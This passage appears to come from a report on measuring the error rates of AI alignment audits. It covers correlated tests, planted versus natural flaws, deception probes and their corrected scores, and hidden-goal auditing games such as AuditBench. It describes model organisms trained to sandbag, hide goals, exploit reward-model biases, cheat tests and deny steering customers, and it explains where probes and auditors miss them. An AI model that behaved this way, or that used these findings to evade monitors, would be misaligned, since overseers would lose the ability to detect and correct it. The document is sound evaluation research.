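Even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit of extra runs. Sixteen runs on one model with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 16 / 8.5, or about 1.9, independent runs, and no number of further runs could raise that above two. Repetition shows how much an agent's results vary, but it provides little evidence about models that the agent has never seen. Similarly, 100,000 answers from one model count as one case when estimating how often a probe misses deceptive models.

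Tests on different models can also be near-duplicates. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 planted behaviours, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of each. Suppose a new tool caught the planted behaviour in all 56. If the versions were independent, the tool's miss rate could still be as high as 5%. If a tool that finds a behaviour in one version always finds it in the other three, the effective sample is 14 and the miss rate could be as high as 19%. The right bound is probably in between, because the versions differ in how hard they are to audit. All 56 models also started from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, so success on all of them would be weaker evidence that the tool works on a model with a different design.

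A suite's makers can therefore improve their estimate more by planting a fifteenth behaviour than by running the first fourteen again.

### Why adding tests may not help much

A push-button suite runs many tests, and one may catch what another misses. Suppose a suite has five tests and each misses half of the flawed models. If their errors are independent, the suite misses about 3% of the flawed models (0.5⁵). If all five tests miss the same models, the suite misses 50%, the same as one test alone.

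Suppose a less extreme case, in which 30% of flawed models have a flaw that none of the five tests can detect, and each test independently misses two-sevenths of the other flawed models. Each test then misses half of all flawed models, as before, but the five together miss just over 30%. Adding more tests with the same blind spot would not bring the figure below 30%.

Parikh and colleagues combine tests by multiplying their likelihood ratios. In their example, raised eye pressure, a damaged optic disc and an abnormal nerve-fibre scan together raise the probability of glaucoma from 2.5% to 98.7%. Multiplying is valid only if the tests' errors are independent, both among patients with the disease and among those without it. The disc examination and the scan both measure damage to the same nerve fibres, so they may well miss the same early cases.

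Interpretability tests can fail together because they read the same activations, and a probe and a steering vector may come from the same training examples. For instance, three of the AuditBench tools share one set of 50 prompts. If a flaw affects the model's activations only when a user raises a certain subject, and none of those prompts covers it, all three tools will miss the flaw.

AuditBench provides an example of a shared miss. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator agent rarely found it by chatting with the model, and none of the five white-box tools helped. With a black-box tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. On the hardest models, no added tool raised the agent's identification rate by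 more than 2.1 percentage points. Shared misses would produce this result, although the agent may also have used some of the tools badly.

Adding tests also increases the false alarm rate. If five tests each have 95% specificity and err independently, together they flag 23% of sound models. Forty such tests would flag 87%. To keep the whole suite at 95% specificity, its makers would have to raise the thresholds until each of the forty tests cleared 99.87% of sound models, and every test would then miss more flawed models.

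For these reasons, nobody can calculate a suite's error rates by multiplying those of its parts. Its makers have to run the complete suite on flawed and sound models, with the final thresholds, and count how often the final report is wrong. They should also publish which flawed models each test missed, so an auditor can see whether a new test would catch models that the existing tests miss.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

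A confidence bound covers only models like those in the test set, which are usually model organisms rather than models with natural flaws. Medicine has a similar problem. Parikh and colleagues warn that a test is less sensitive to early disease than to severe disease. In Liu and Yang's experiment, too, the flaw the auditor missed was the smallest planted reversal.

There is good evidence that some planted flaws are unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms made by fine-tuning ordinary models, which means training them further on a small, specialised set of texts. They fed unrelated web text to each model before and after fine-tuning, recorded the activations on the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the two versions. They converted this difference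 into words and used it as a steering vector. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Its difference vector yielded the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and adding it while the model wrote a joke about a barista put a "cozy cat coffee" in the joke.

An AI agent that had these results and could question the model five times identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models. The best agent without access to internals did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. But when the researchers examined models that had gone through broad training for chat, they found few traces or none. They suspect that narrow fine-tuning causes a kind of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can improve by representing cakes all the time, even when the text it is processing is about something else. In support of this, they found that removing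 the difference from the activations made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. A natural flaw that develops over months of varied training may leave no such constant signal, so a tool's success on narrow model organisms could overstate its sensitivity.

Minder and colleagues propose mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data as a remedy. In their tests, one part unrelated text to ten parts specialised text weakened the traces considerably. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found the remedy less reliable. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated text made the quirk clearly harder to identify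 in two, made it clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

The training method had a large effect on detection, even though the models behaved alike. The quirk was often among the hardest to detect when the researchers built it into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise than adding it afterwards. They also trained new models to imitate the outputs of the first ones. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the first models but only 16.3% on the imitators. If these rates were the sensitivities in the earlier example, with its 10% prior and 95% specificity, a clean result would leave a 6.4% chance of a flaw in the first models and 8.9% in the imitators. A tool's published error rate may therefore depend heavily on how researchers built the test models.

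More realistic models can also be easier to interpret, however. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reanalysed 19 models with the same three quirks and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Fine-tuning had damaged the others, which seems to have obscured the quirk. In a new set of models with planted biases in medical reasoning, the Jacobian lens revealed more about models with a racial bias when their medical accuracy was higher, but less about models with a gender bias when their chat quality was higher. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that realism caused the differences.

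Some planted flaws may also be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers often train model organisms specifically to hide the flaw. A model whose flaw arose by accident may have had no such training. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models to underperform directly, without reasoning about it in writing, so auditors could not catch them by reading their reasoning. A natural sandbagger that planned its strategy in writing might be easier to catch. However, a capable model might adapt its behaviour to tests it knows about, which would make it harder to catch than any model in the test set.

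An error rate measured on planted flaws could therefore be too high or too low for natural ones, and testing more model organisms of the same kind would not show which. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models built in many different ways. An auditor could then report the tool's sensitivity for each construction method, base the conclusion on the lowest, and state that even this figure may not hold for natural flaws.

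## Claims about deception

Researchers have to decide which answers are deceptive before they can measure how often a test misses deceptive models. Anyone can check whether a model shows a planted quirk, such as a preference for Italian food. Deception is harder to label because it depends on both what an answer says and why the model gave it.

### What "no deception detected" would assert

Suppose a company's sales assistant tells a customer that a contract has no cancellation fee, when it does. The assistant may have read an outdated price list, which is an error. It may have had no information and made up a plausible answer, which is a hallucination. Training may have rewarded it for saying "no fee" whenever a customer mentions cancelling, so that it now says this automatically. The customer may have asked it to play a dishonest salesman in a sketch. Or the assistant may know about the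 fee and deny it so that the customer will sign. It could use the same words in every case, but only the last is strategic deception.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about an outcome. It uses a scale originally developed for animals to distinguish strategic deception from simpler behaviour. A stick insect's body fools predators, but the insect takes no action to fool them and cannot stop. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner about needing the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what the bet will make an opponent believe, and would bet differently against someone who never folds. Smith and colleagues want a detector to catch behaviour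 like the poker player's.

An observer can test for the difference by changing what the audience believes. If the owner is plainly sceptical and the dog keeps whining in the same way, the whining is probably a learned response.

In one example from Smith and colleagues, a model summarises loan applications and a second copy of the model approves or rejects them. Training rewarded the first model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but would want further experiments. A regulator would care about the discrimination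 either way, but if it was a habit, a deception probe that did not flag the summaries would be working correctly.

"No deception detected" could mean that the model said nothing false, that it said nothing it believed to be false, or that it never tried to mislead anyone. One of these claims can be true of a model when another is false.

### Why the error rate is unknown

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet measure how well a detector finds strategic deception. Their argument starts from the need for test cases that researchers have confidently labelled as deceptive or honest. Without those labels, researchers cannot count a detector's misses or false alarms.

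The next premise is that labelling a case requires knowing the model's beliefs and aims. The sales assistant's denial is strategic deception only if the assistant believed there was a fee and wanted the customer to think otherwise. Smith and colleagues treat a model as having a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the model does. Someone who knows an agent's desires and actions can often work out its beliefs. Hunger and fear are reasonable guesses about an animal's desires, but a language model's desires and beliefs are both uncertain. A chat model also does little except make statements, so an observer has no equivalent of watching a person unlock a door after denying having the key.

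The last premise is that existing test sets do not reliably provide this knowledge. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, then assured the president that the documents were safe. MASK would label this a lie, but the model seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

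A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini give up the new identity. When they told it only to pretend to be Qwen, it gave up the identity once invited to stop role-playing. A test set that labels "I am Qwen" as a lie may therefore include honest mistakes.

Labelling errors can also hide deception. In another MASK scenario, a visitor asks a church's AI assistant whether the staff know of any rodents in the building. The assistant says yes, but makes up the detail that the problem is confined to areas completely separate from the sanctuary. MASK labels the answer honest because it checks only whether the reply contradicts the proposition that the staff know about the rodents.

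If the premises hold, a detector's sensitivity to strategic deception is unknown, though it may still be high. These labelling mistakes can affect a whole test set, so they matter more than a few random ones would. If every "lie" in the set is role-play, a perfect score shows only that the detector recognises role-play. Some labels are doubtful for simpler reasons. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had a model check the answer key behind a set of supposed lies about hazardous science. The model disputed the key for 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

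### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and judge each one useful but insufficient alone.

Researchers could ignore the model's motives and look only for statements it believes to be false. They would still need to know what the model believes, and to decide whether lines it writes for a fictional character count. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may believe its answers, having learned that the phrase changes which answer is right.

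Another option is to take labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the sales assistant writes that it will hide the fee to get a signature, the label is fairly reliable. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the chain of thought doesn't mention it, so a detector could score well by recognising only deception that the model has put into words. More capable models may also need to write down less of their reasoning.

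Fine-tuning lets researchers choose which belief to train into a model, but it may change what the model says without changing what it believes, and checking for the belief raises the same difficulties as before. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Taylor and colleagues, for instance, had written that their sandbagging models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

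Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 model organisms that state their hidden belief in their chain of thought. Some believe that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. When one translates the user's sentence "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. The ending is good evidence of the belief, but the method is partly circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting a lie, so researchers can build test cases only from lies that some method can expose.

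Researchers could also study deception in ordinary use, where an agent's actions may contradict its words. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test and then report that every test passed. But behavior in real settings has more competing explanations, and in 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in such settings. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents have since escaped their test environments and tried to mislead people. These incidents are better candidates for strategic deception, but researchers would still have to rule out a reflex or a misunderstood instruction.

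Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. But they argue that nobody could confirm this without clear cases of strategic deception, and a developer needs that confirmation before delaying a release because the detector raised an alarm.

They also suggest a way to test a detector without labelling individual statements. Two equally capable models would play a game that rewards lying, and only one would have the detector. If that player won more often, the detector would be providing useful information. But the detector might have learned a feature of the game, such as which role a player holds, and current models might struggle to lie well without written reasoning.

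### How deception probes have scored

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported a prominent early success in detecting deception with a linear probe. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserted the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the", as the model's own answer. They trained the probe to classify, from the model's activations, which instruction it had received. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that cutting the statement short kept the probe from simply learning to recognise false statements.

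The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests that included insider trading and deliberate underperformance. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers.

Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens from all the answers, instead of each answer's average score as the paper described. After they corrected this, the share of deceptive answers caught in the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. If an answer had a 10% prior chance of being deceptive, a clean result would lower that chance to 2.9% with the corrected threshold, compared with 0.4% under the original one.

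Natarajan and colleagues tried the same design on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, with ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.984, on a set where the model was instructed to lie, to 0.374, on a set from MASK. A score below 0.5 means the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about whether the company had known of software faults before two crashes. The probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suspect it was responding to the conflict between the truth and the role. The probe also flagged harmless fiction.

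Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and evasion. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, while the best single probe for all ten datasets reached only 0.721. They therefore advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and choose a probe to match, but a push-button suite uses the same probes on every model. Boxo, Socha and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, also found signs that models represent deception in more than one way. They counted between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in the activations that carried information about deception, depending on the model.

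Other work has identified things that probes may detect instead of lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier evidence that linear probes can confuse lying with negation, so that "The sky is not blue" looks much like "The sky is green". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed to separate true answers from false ones, especially when both appeared under the same character's instructions.

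To find out why, the researchers wrote questions whose true answer was the less likely one, contradicted a character's private belief, or broke an instruction. In one question, the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]". A probe that tracks truth should favour "(13)", while one that tracks obedience will favour "[11]". Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, trained partly on true answers that broke instructions, passed all three.

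Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false statement as a lie whenever the model's default assistant persona knows it is false, but Smith and colleagues would regard many such statements as ambiguous. If a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat and a probe doesn't flag it, the probe fails by one definition but may be right by another. Auditors therefore have to state in their report which definition they use.

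Cooney and colleagues found a larger drop when they moved from lies requested by a prompt to lies instilled by training. The Apollo design's median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where chance is 0.5. If the probe still cleared 99% of honest answers, a score of 0.52 would mean that it caught only about 5% of the lies. For a newer probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", the score fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

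Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so the activations held some information that was lost at the chosen thresholds. But an auditor would need labelled lies from the model under audit to choose a better threshold. A language model that read the chain of thought did best, with an AUROC of 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible there.

Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI have the strongest recent results. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations of 28 kinds, and their larger probes combine information from several layers and many tokens. On tests in which agents secretly pursued a harmful side task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. At a 1% false alarm rate, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of one agent's harmful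 steps than a language-model monitor did.

They also tested their probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms and one of their own, asking each about hidden goals that it did or did not have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately does badly at maths. The researchers argue that this model may not believe it has the goal when asked about it. Its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

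More varied training data and larger probes therefore seem to help, but a much simpler method did about as well on these hidden goals. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for their largest type of probe. An auditor could use it without reading any activations.

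Their own model organism steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. When the system prompt says the customer is on the free tier, the model behaves normally. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 2% of honest answers. With free-tier customers, it flagged the same denial only 2% of the time, no more often than it flagged honest answers.

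| Probe and test | Deceptive answers missed | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, role-playing test, as published | 4% | 1% of ordinary chat answers |
| The same test, as corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 26.8% | 1% of ordinary chat answers |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, business mode | 6% | 2% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, free mode | 98% | 2% |

The denial in free mode may not be a lie in the narrow sense, because the persona active there may not "believe" it has the goal. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) raises the possibility that a model could deceive by switching to an ignorant persona, even though "no persona is ever lying". But an auditor who ran the probe only in free mode would clear a model that misleads business customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that ambitious audits before deployment must wait for a better understanding of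 personas.

Reading more of the model's layers may not solve these problems either. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie-detection probes on four language models while varying the auditor's access. More access did not always improve detection of kinds of lies absent from the training data, although larger probes continued to help.

### Is it enough to detect false statements?

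Some audits may not need to establish a motive. A regulator might only want to know whether the sales assistant states fees that contradict the price list it was given. Researchers can label such cases by comparing each answer with the list, so they can measure a detector's misses and false alarms. Most of Hollinsworth and colleagues' training data is of this kind, and they estimate that only 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

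Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker, which they consider plausible, is that detectors give auditors useful leads, even if they sometimes respond to general misbehaviour. The stronger, which they consider far out of reach, is that detectors support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a certain goal. A narrow claim about stated fees falls between the two, because auditors can use the price list to establish which statements are false without a deep theory of the model's beliefs.

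A customer in the second month of a contract might ask whether cancelling would cost anything. If the assistant replies, "There is no fee during the first 30 days," this is true, but the customer may wrongly conclude that cancelling is free. If the assistant chose the sentence to create that impression, it has strategically deceived the customer, yet even a perfect falsehood detector would not flag it. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading but true statements from what their probes aim to detect.

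A follow-up question might expose the deception. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) suggests asking the model whether it answered as a fully informed user would expect. The auditor inserts "yes" as the model's reply and checks whether the detector flags it as a lie. If the assistant believes the customer would have wanted to hear about the fee, it knows that "yes" is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a similar method to catch sabotage, asking agents whether they had done anything the user had not requested.

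For the cancellation fee, the method would work only if the assistant had formed a belief about what the customer wanted to know and the persona answering the follow-up shared that belief. The sabotage results do not show how often both conditions hold when a statement is true but misleading. An auditor whose method has low error rates for false statements could therefore report that the assistant probably does not misstate its fees, but not that it never misleads customers about them.

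## Claims about hidden goals

A model can pursue a hidden goal without saying anything false, so even a perfect lie detector would not settle whether it has one. A travel assistant that secretly favours one airline could quote every fare correctly and list that airline first. To find such a goal, an auditor has to notice a pattern across many answers and work out what purpose it serves.

### What counts as a hidden goal

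Suppose a model repeatedly adds chocolate to recipes that don't need it. A recurring odd behaviour like this is a quirk. It may be only a habit that the model adds chocolate to any recipe because training rewarded doing so. Or the quirk may serve a goal, which is an outcome the model pursues by whatever means are available. A model whose goal is a high score, and which has learned that chocolate raises its score, will switch to something else once it learns that the alternative scores better. The goal is hidden if the model does not disclose it when asked.

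An auditor who has found a habit in a model knows roughly where it will appear again, but a goal can produce behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Even with a long list of a model's quirks, a regulator may therefore be unable to predict what the model will do in a new situation.

An auditor can show that a model has a hidden goal by confirming one example, but would have to rule out every possible goal, including those nobody has thought of, to show that it has none. Auditing games usually test only the easier task, because the players know that someone planted a goal and can stop once they find it. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, still hopes that such games can support the harder claim. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, he proposed giving a new model to people with proven skill at finding goals: "if they fail to find one, that will provide some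 assurance." The strength of that assurance depends on how often those people find goals that researchers have planted.

### A blind game with four human teams

Marks and colleagues reported the first blind auditing game of this kind in March 2025. They gave a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, the goal of pleasing reward models. A reward model scores a chat model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement, and it may have biases that people do not share. The researchers invented 52 such biases, including preferences for chocolate in recipes and for a variable naming style that Python programmers seldom use.

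*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original team planted the goal. The team first trained the model on invented documents that described the biases. They then used example answers, followed by reinforcement learning, to train it to exploit the biases and conceal that it was doing so. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, told VentureBeat that the project took several months.

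Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API and did not find the goal despite extensive efforts.

Sparse autoencoders gave the teams one way to identify the goal. According to Szablewski and colleagues, auditors did this by inspecting which components were active. Some components responded when the model was considering its goal, even if the user had asked about something harmless. This helps an auditor because the model's answers to harmless questions may not reveal the goal. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the sparse autoencoder in this game had also been trained on the invented documents. It therefore had an unusually good chance of forming components that matched the planted goal, an advantage that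 a suite with a ready-made sparse autoencoder would lack.

Another way to uncover the goal did not require access to the model's activations. The researchers had trained the model to hide its goal when it spoke as the assistant, but not when it wrote the user's side of the conversation. When they made it write the user's next message, it sometimes revealed the goal.

The game cannot show how much the training data contributed, because the three successful teams had both the data and the weights. The data may have helped a great deal, since an auditor who found one of the invented documents could read a description of a bias and then check whether the model exploited it. A goal that arose by accident would probably not come with documents explaining it, although the training data might still contain examples that rewarded it.

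All three teams succeeded, but they examined the same model, so their results count as one case. By the formula for small samples, one success in one case is consistent with a miss rate as high as 95%.

### The same goal in another model

Sheshadri, who also led AuditBench, and the rest of the replication team planted the same goal in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. To check whether they had planted a goal or only a collection of habits, they left five biases out of the later training, so the model had read about them but had never learned from examples that exploited them. The model still exploited these biases, which suggests that it had learned something more general than "add chocolate" or "recommend a film". A version that learned only by imitating high-scoring answers did not carry the behaviour over to the five biases in the same way, so the training method can affect whether a model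 acquires a goal or a set of habits.

The replication shows why relying on one successful technique is risky. In the original game, the model revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when made to write the user's message, and in 11.4% when asked to continue a third-person description of the assistant. If samples are independent, an auditor would need about 250 samples with the first technique, or 25 with the second, for a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each technique 100 times on the replicated model, and both essentially failed. They had trained the model to resist questioning as the assistant, and the resistance spread to the other roles.

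A sparse autoencoder that had never been trained on the invented documents still had a component that responded whenever the model exploited a bias, whether it was adding needless decimal places, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. The same component responded to the invented documents, and the model seemed to have linked these unrelated quirks to a common idea. The researchers found the component among the 20 most active after adding up each one's activity at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, over all the prompts from the later training.

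An auditor who did not know the goal might have overlooked this component. In the original Llama model, it responds mainly to text about chemistry and technology, and only sometimes to text about machine learning. An automatic label based on ordinary text would therefore probably not have mentioned reward models. The researchers knew what they were looking for and had the training prompts. They did not run an auditing game on the replicated model, and do not know whether the component would have led a team to the goal.

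### Replacing the teams with agents

An AI agent can play a game afresh as many times as researchers like, whereas human teams can play only once because they then know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an investigator agent found the goal of the original Claude model in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one investigation, those tools led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by questioning the model.

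The agent tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 43% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise which attempt was right, which the combining agent partly did.

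Anthropic says that interpretability tools and access to the training data were both key to winning. This is better evidence about the importance of training data than the human game provides, but this game had planted documents to find. The researchers had also used the game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be lower on other models. On the other hand, the agent sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person would not.

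A separate agent searched more widely by holding hundreds of conversations with each model, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. But it returned many conversations that might or might not be worrying, and a person had to review them.

### AuditBench

A tool that works on one model with one goal may fail on the next, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, AuditBench. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in a particular setting. One model's output contains hidden messages about AI welfare, but only when the task appears to be generating synthetic data.

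The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way. They then taught every model not to confess. Some models only imitated answers that kept the secret, while others were trained with KTO, a method that also penalises answers that give it away. Combining these choices produced four versions of each behaviour, and 56 models in total.

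Sheshadri and colleagues report in a post about the benchmark that models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before KTO training against confessing and about 2% after it. For models that had learned from conversations, the rate fell from about 9% to about 1%.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target in every run, and in most runs it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The experiment included 11,648 investigations, with 16 runs of each of the 13 tool configurations on each target model.

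| What the agent had besides chat | How the tool works | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes many fragments of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | A helper model sets up many conversations, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | A helper model writes many questions and the opening words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
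| Nothing | Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Petri summaries | Another auditing agent tests the target on preset scenarios and summarises what happened | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A steering vector pushes the target towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box and scaffolded, meaning that a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs and sends them to the target in one batch. Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone.

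The target's training affected the agent's success as much as the tool did. Across all configurations, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which were trained on documents without KTO, and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models, so its average on the other two groups must have been only about 31%. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 may well continue a fragment of text with similar material, and nobody knows whether this method would also reveal a goal that arose naturally.

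Similarly, the five white-box tools that the researchers tested raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with KTO training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points if the model had learned from documents and by 3.8 if it had learned from conversations. These hardest models were the most thoroughly trained to conceal something, and they are the models whose internals an auditor would most want to examine.

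AuditBench also measures the discovery of quirks more directly than the discovery of goals. One of its quirks is growing more peppy as a conversation goes on, which need not serve any goal. Two others, wanting users to become emotionally attached and favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, do sound like goals. But the researchers confirmed that each quirk had been planted by checking that the model showed the behaviour in 50 suitable scenarios, and a model that had the habit but not the goal could pass that check.

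### One behaviour that sparse autoencoders helped to find

One of the 14 behaviours is to express scepticism about regulating AI, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On an easy version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder.

The tool gave the agent a filtered list of active components. Several had labels related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. Because of these labels, the agent asked the model about AI policy until it saw that the model's objections were selective.

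A fully automated suite would have produced only the list of active components. That list would not by itself establish a hidden goal, because components about AI governance might also be active in a model that has no hidden goal and is answering questions about its own purpose.

Other tools also did better on this model. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 of 16 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, neither of which reads activations. The case was also favourable to the sparse autoencoder, because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the easier models, including this one.

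### Why agents waste good evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent to see whether it produced useful evidence. They ran the tool on fixed inputs and had a language model judge whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but helped the agent little. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations for it.

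Agents neglect tools that work. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. It also used prefilling badly, often supplying opening words that the target would probably have written anyway instead of forcing an unusual start. Scaffolding corrects this by taking the choice away from the agent. An automated suite would do the same because it runs every test every time. This is the best argument for automation that AuditBench provides.

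Tools can also distract agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries did help agents identify a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, which they did in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But agents with the summaries identified a model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Honesty steering was worse, because the steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agents then investigated.

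Agents may not form the right hypothesis even when they have good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder output included a component for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue to anyone who already knows about the cheating, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the Petri summaries directly described a model whose enthusiasm kept rising, but the agents mistook this for flattery.

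Scaffolding does not help with the last two problems, and a suite without an agent would leave them to whoever reads its output. A regulator given a list of components would have to pick out the relevant ones and guess what they meant, without being able to question the model further.

### What the success rates leave out

The 58% success rate is not a sensitivity, because the agent had to guess on every run and only one in ten guesses had to be right. The agent would presumably have made guesses about a sound model too, but AuditBench includes no sound models, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

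That gap matters for any conclusion about hidden goals. Suppose a test based on the best configuration flags 58% of flawed models, and a model has a 10% chance of being flawed before it is tested. If the test clears 95% of sound models, a clean result lowers that chance to 4.7%. If it clears only half of them, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8.5%. Few auditing games include sound models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two, and its auditors flagged neither.

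Some of the scoring may be too harsh on the agent. Llama has quirks of its own, which the researchers did not remove, and a guess that correctly described one of them would still count as wrong because it was not the planted quirk.

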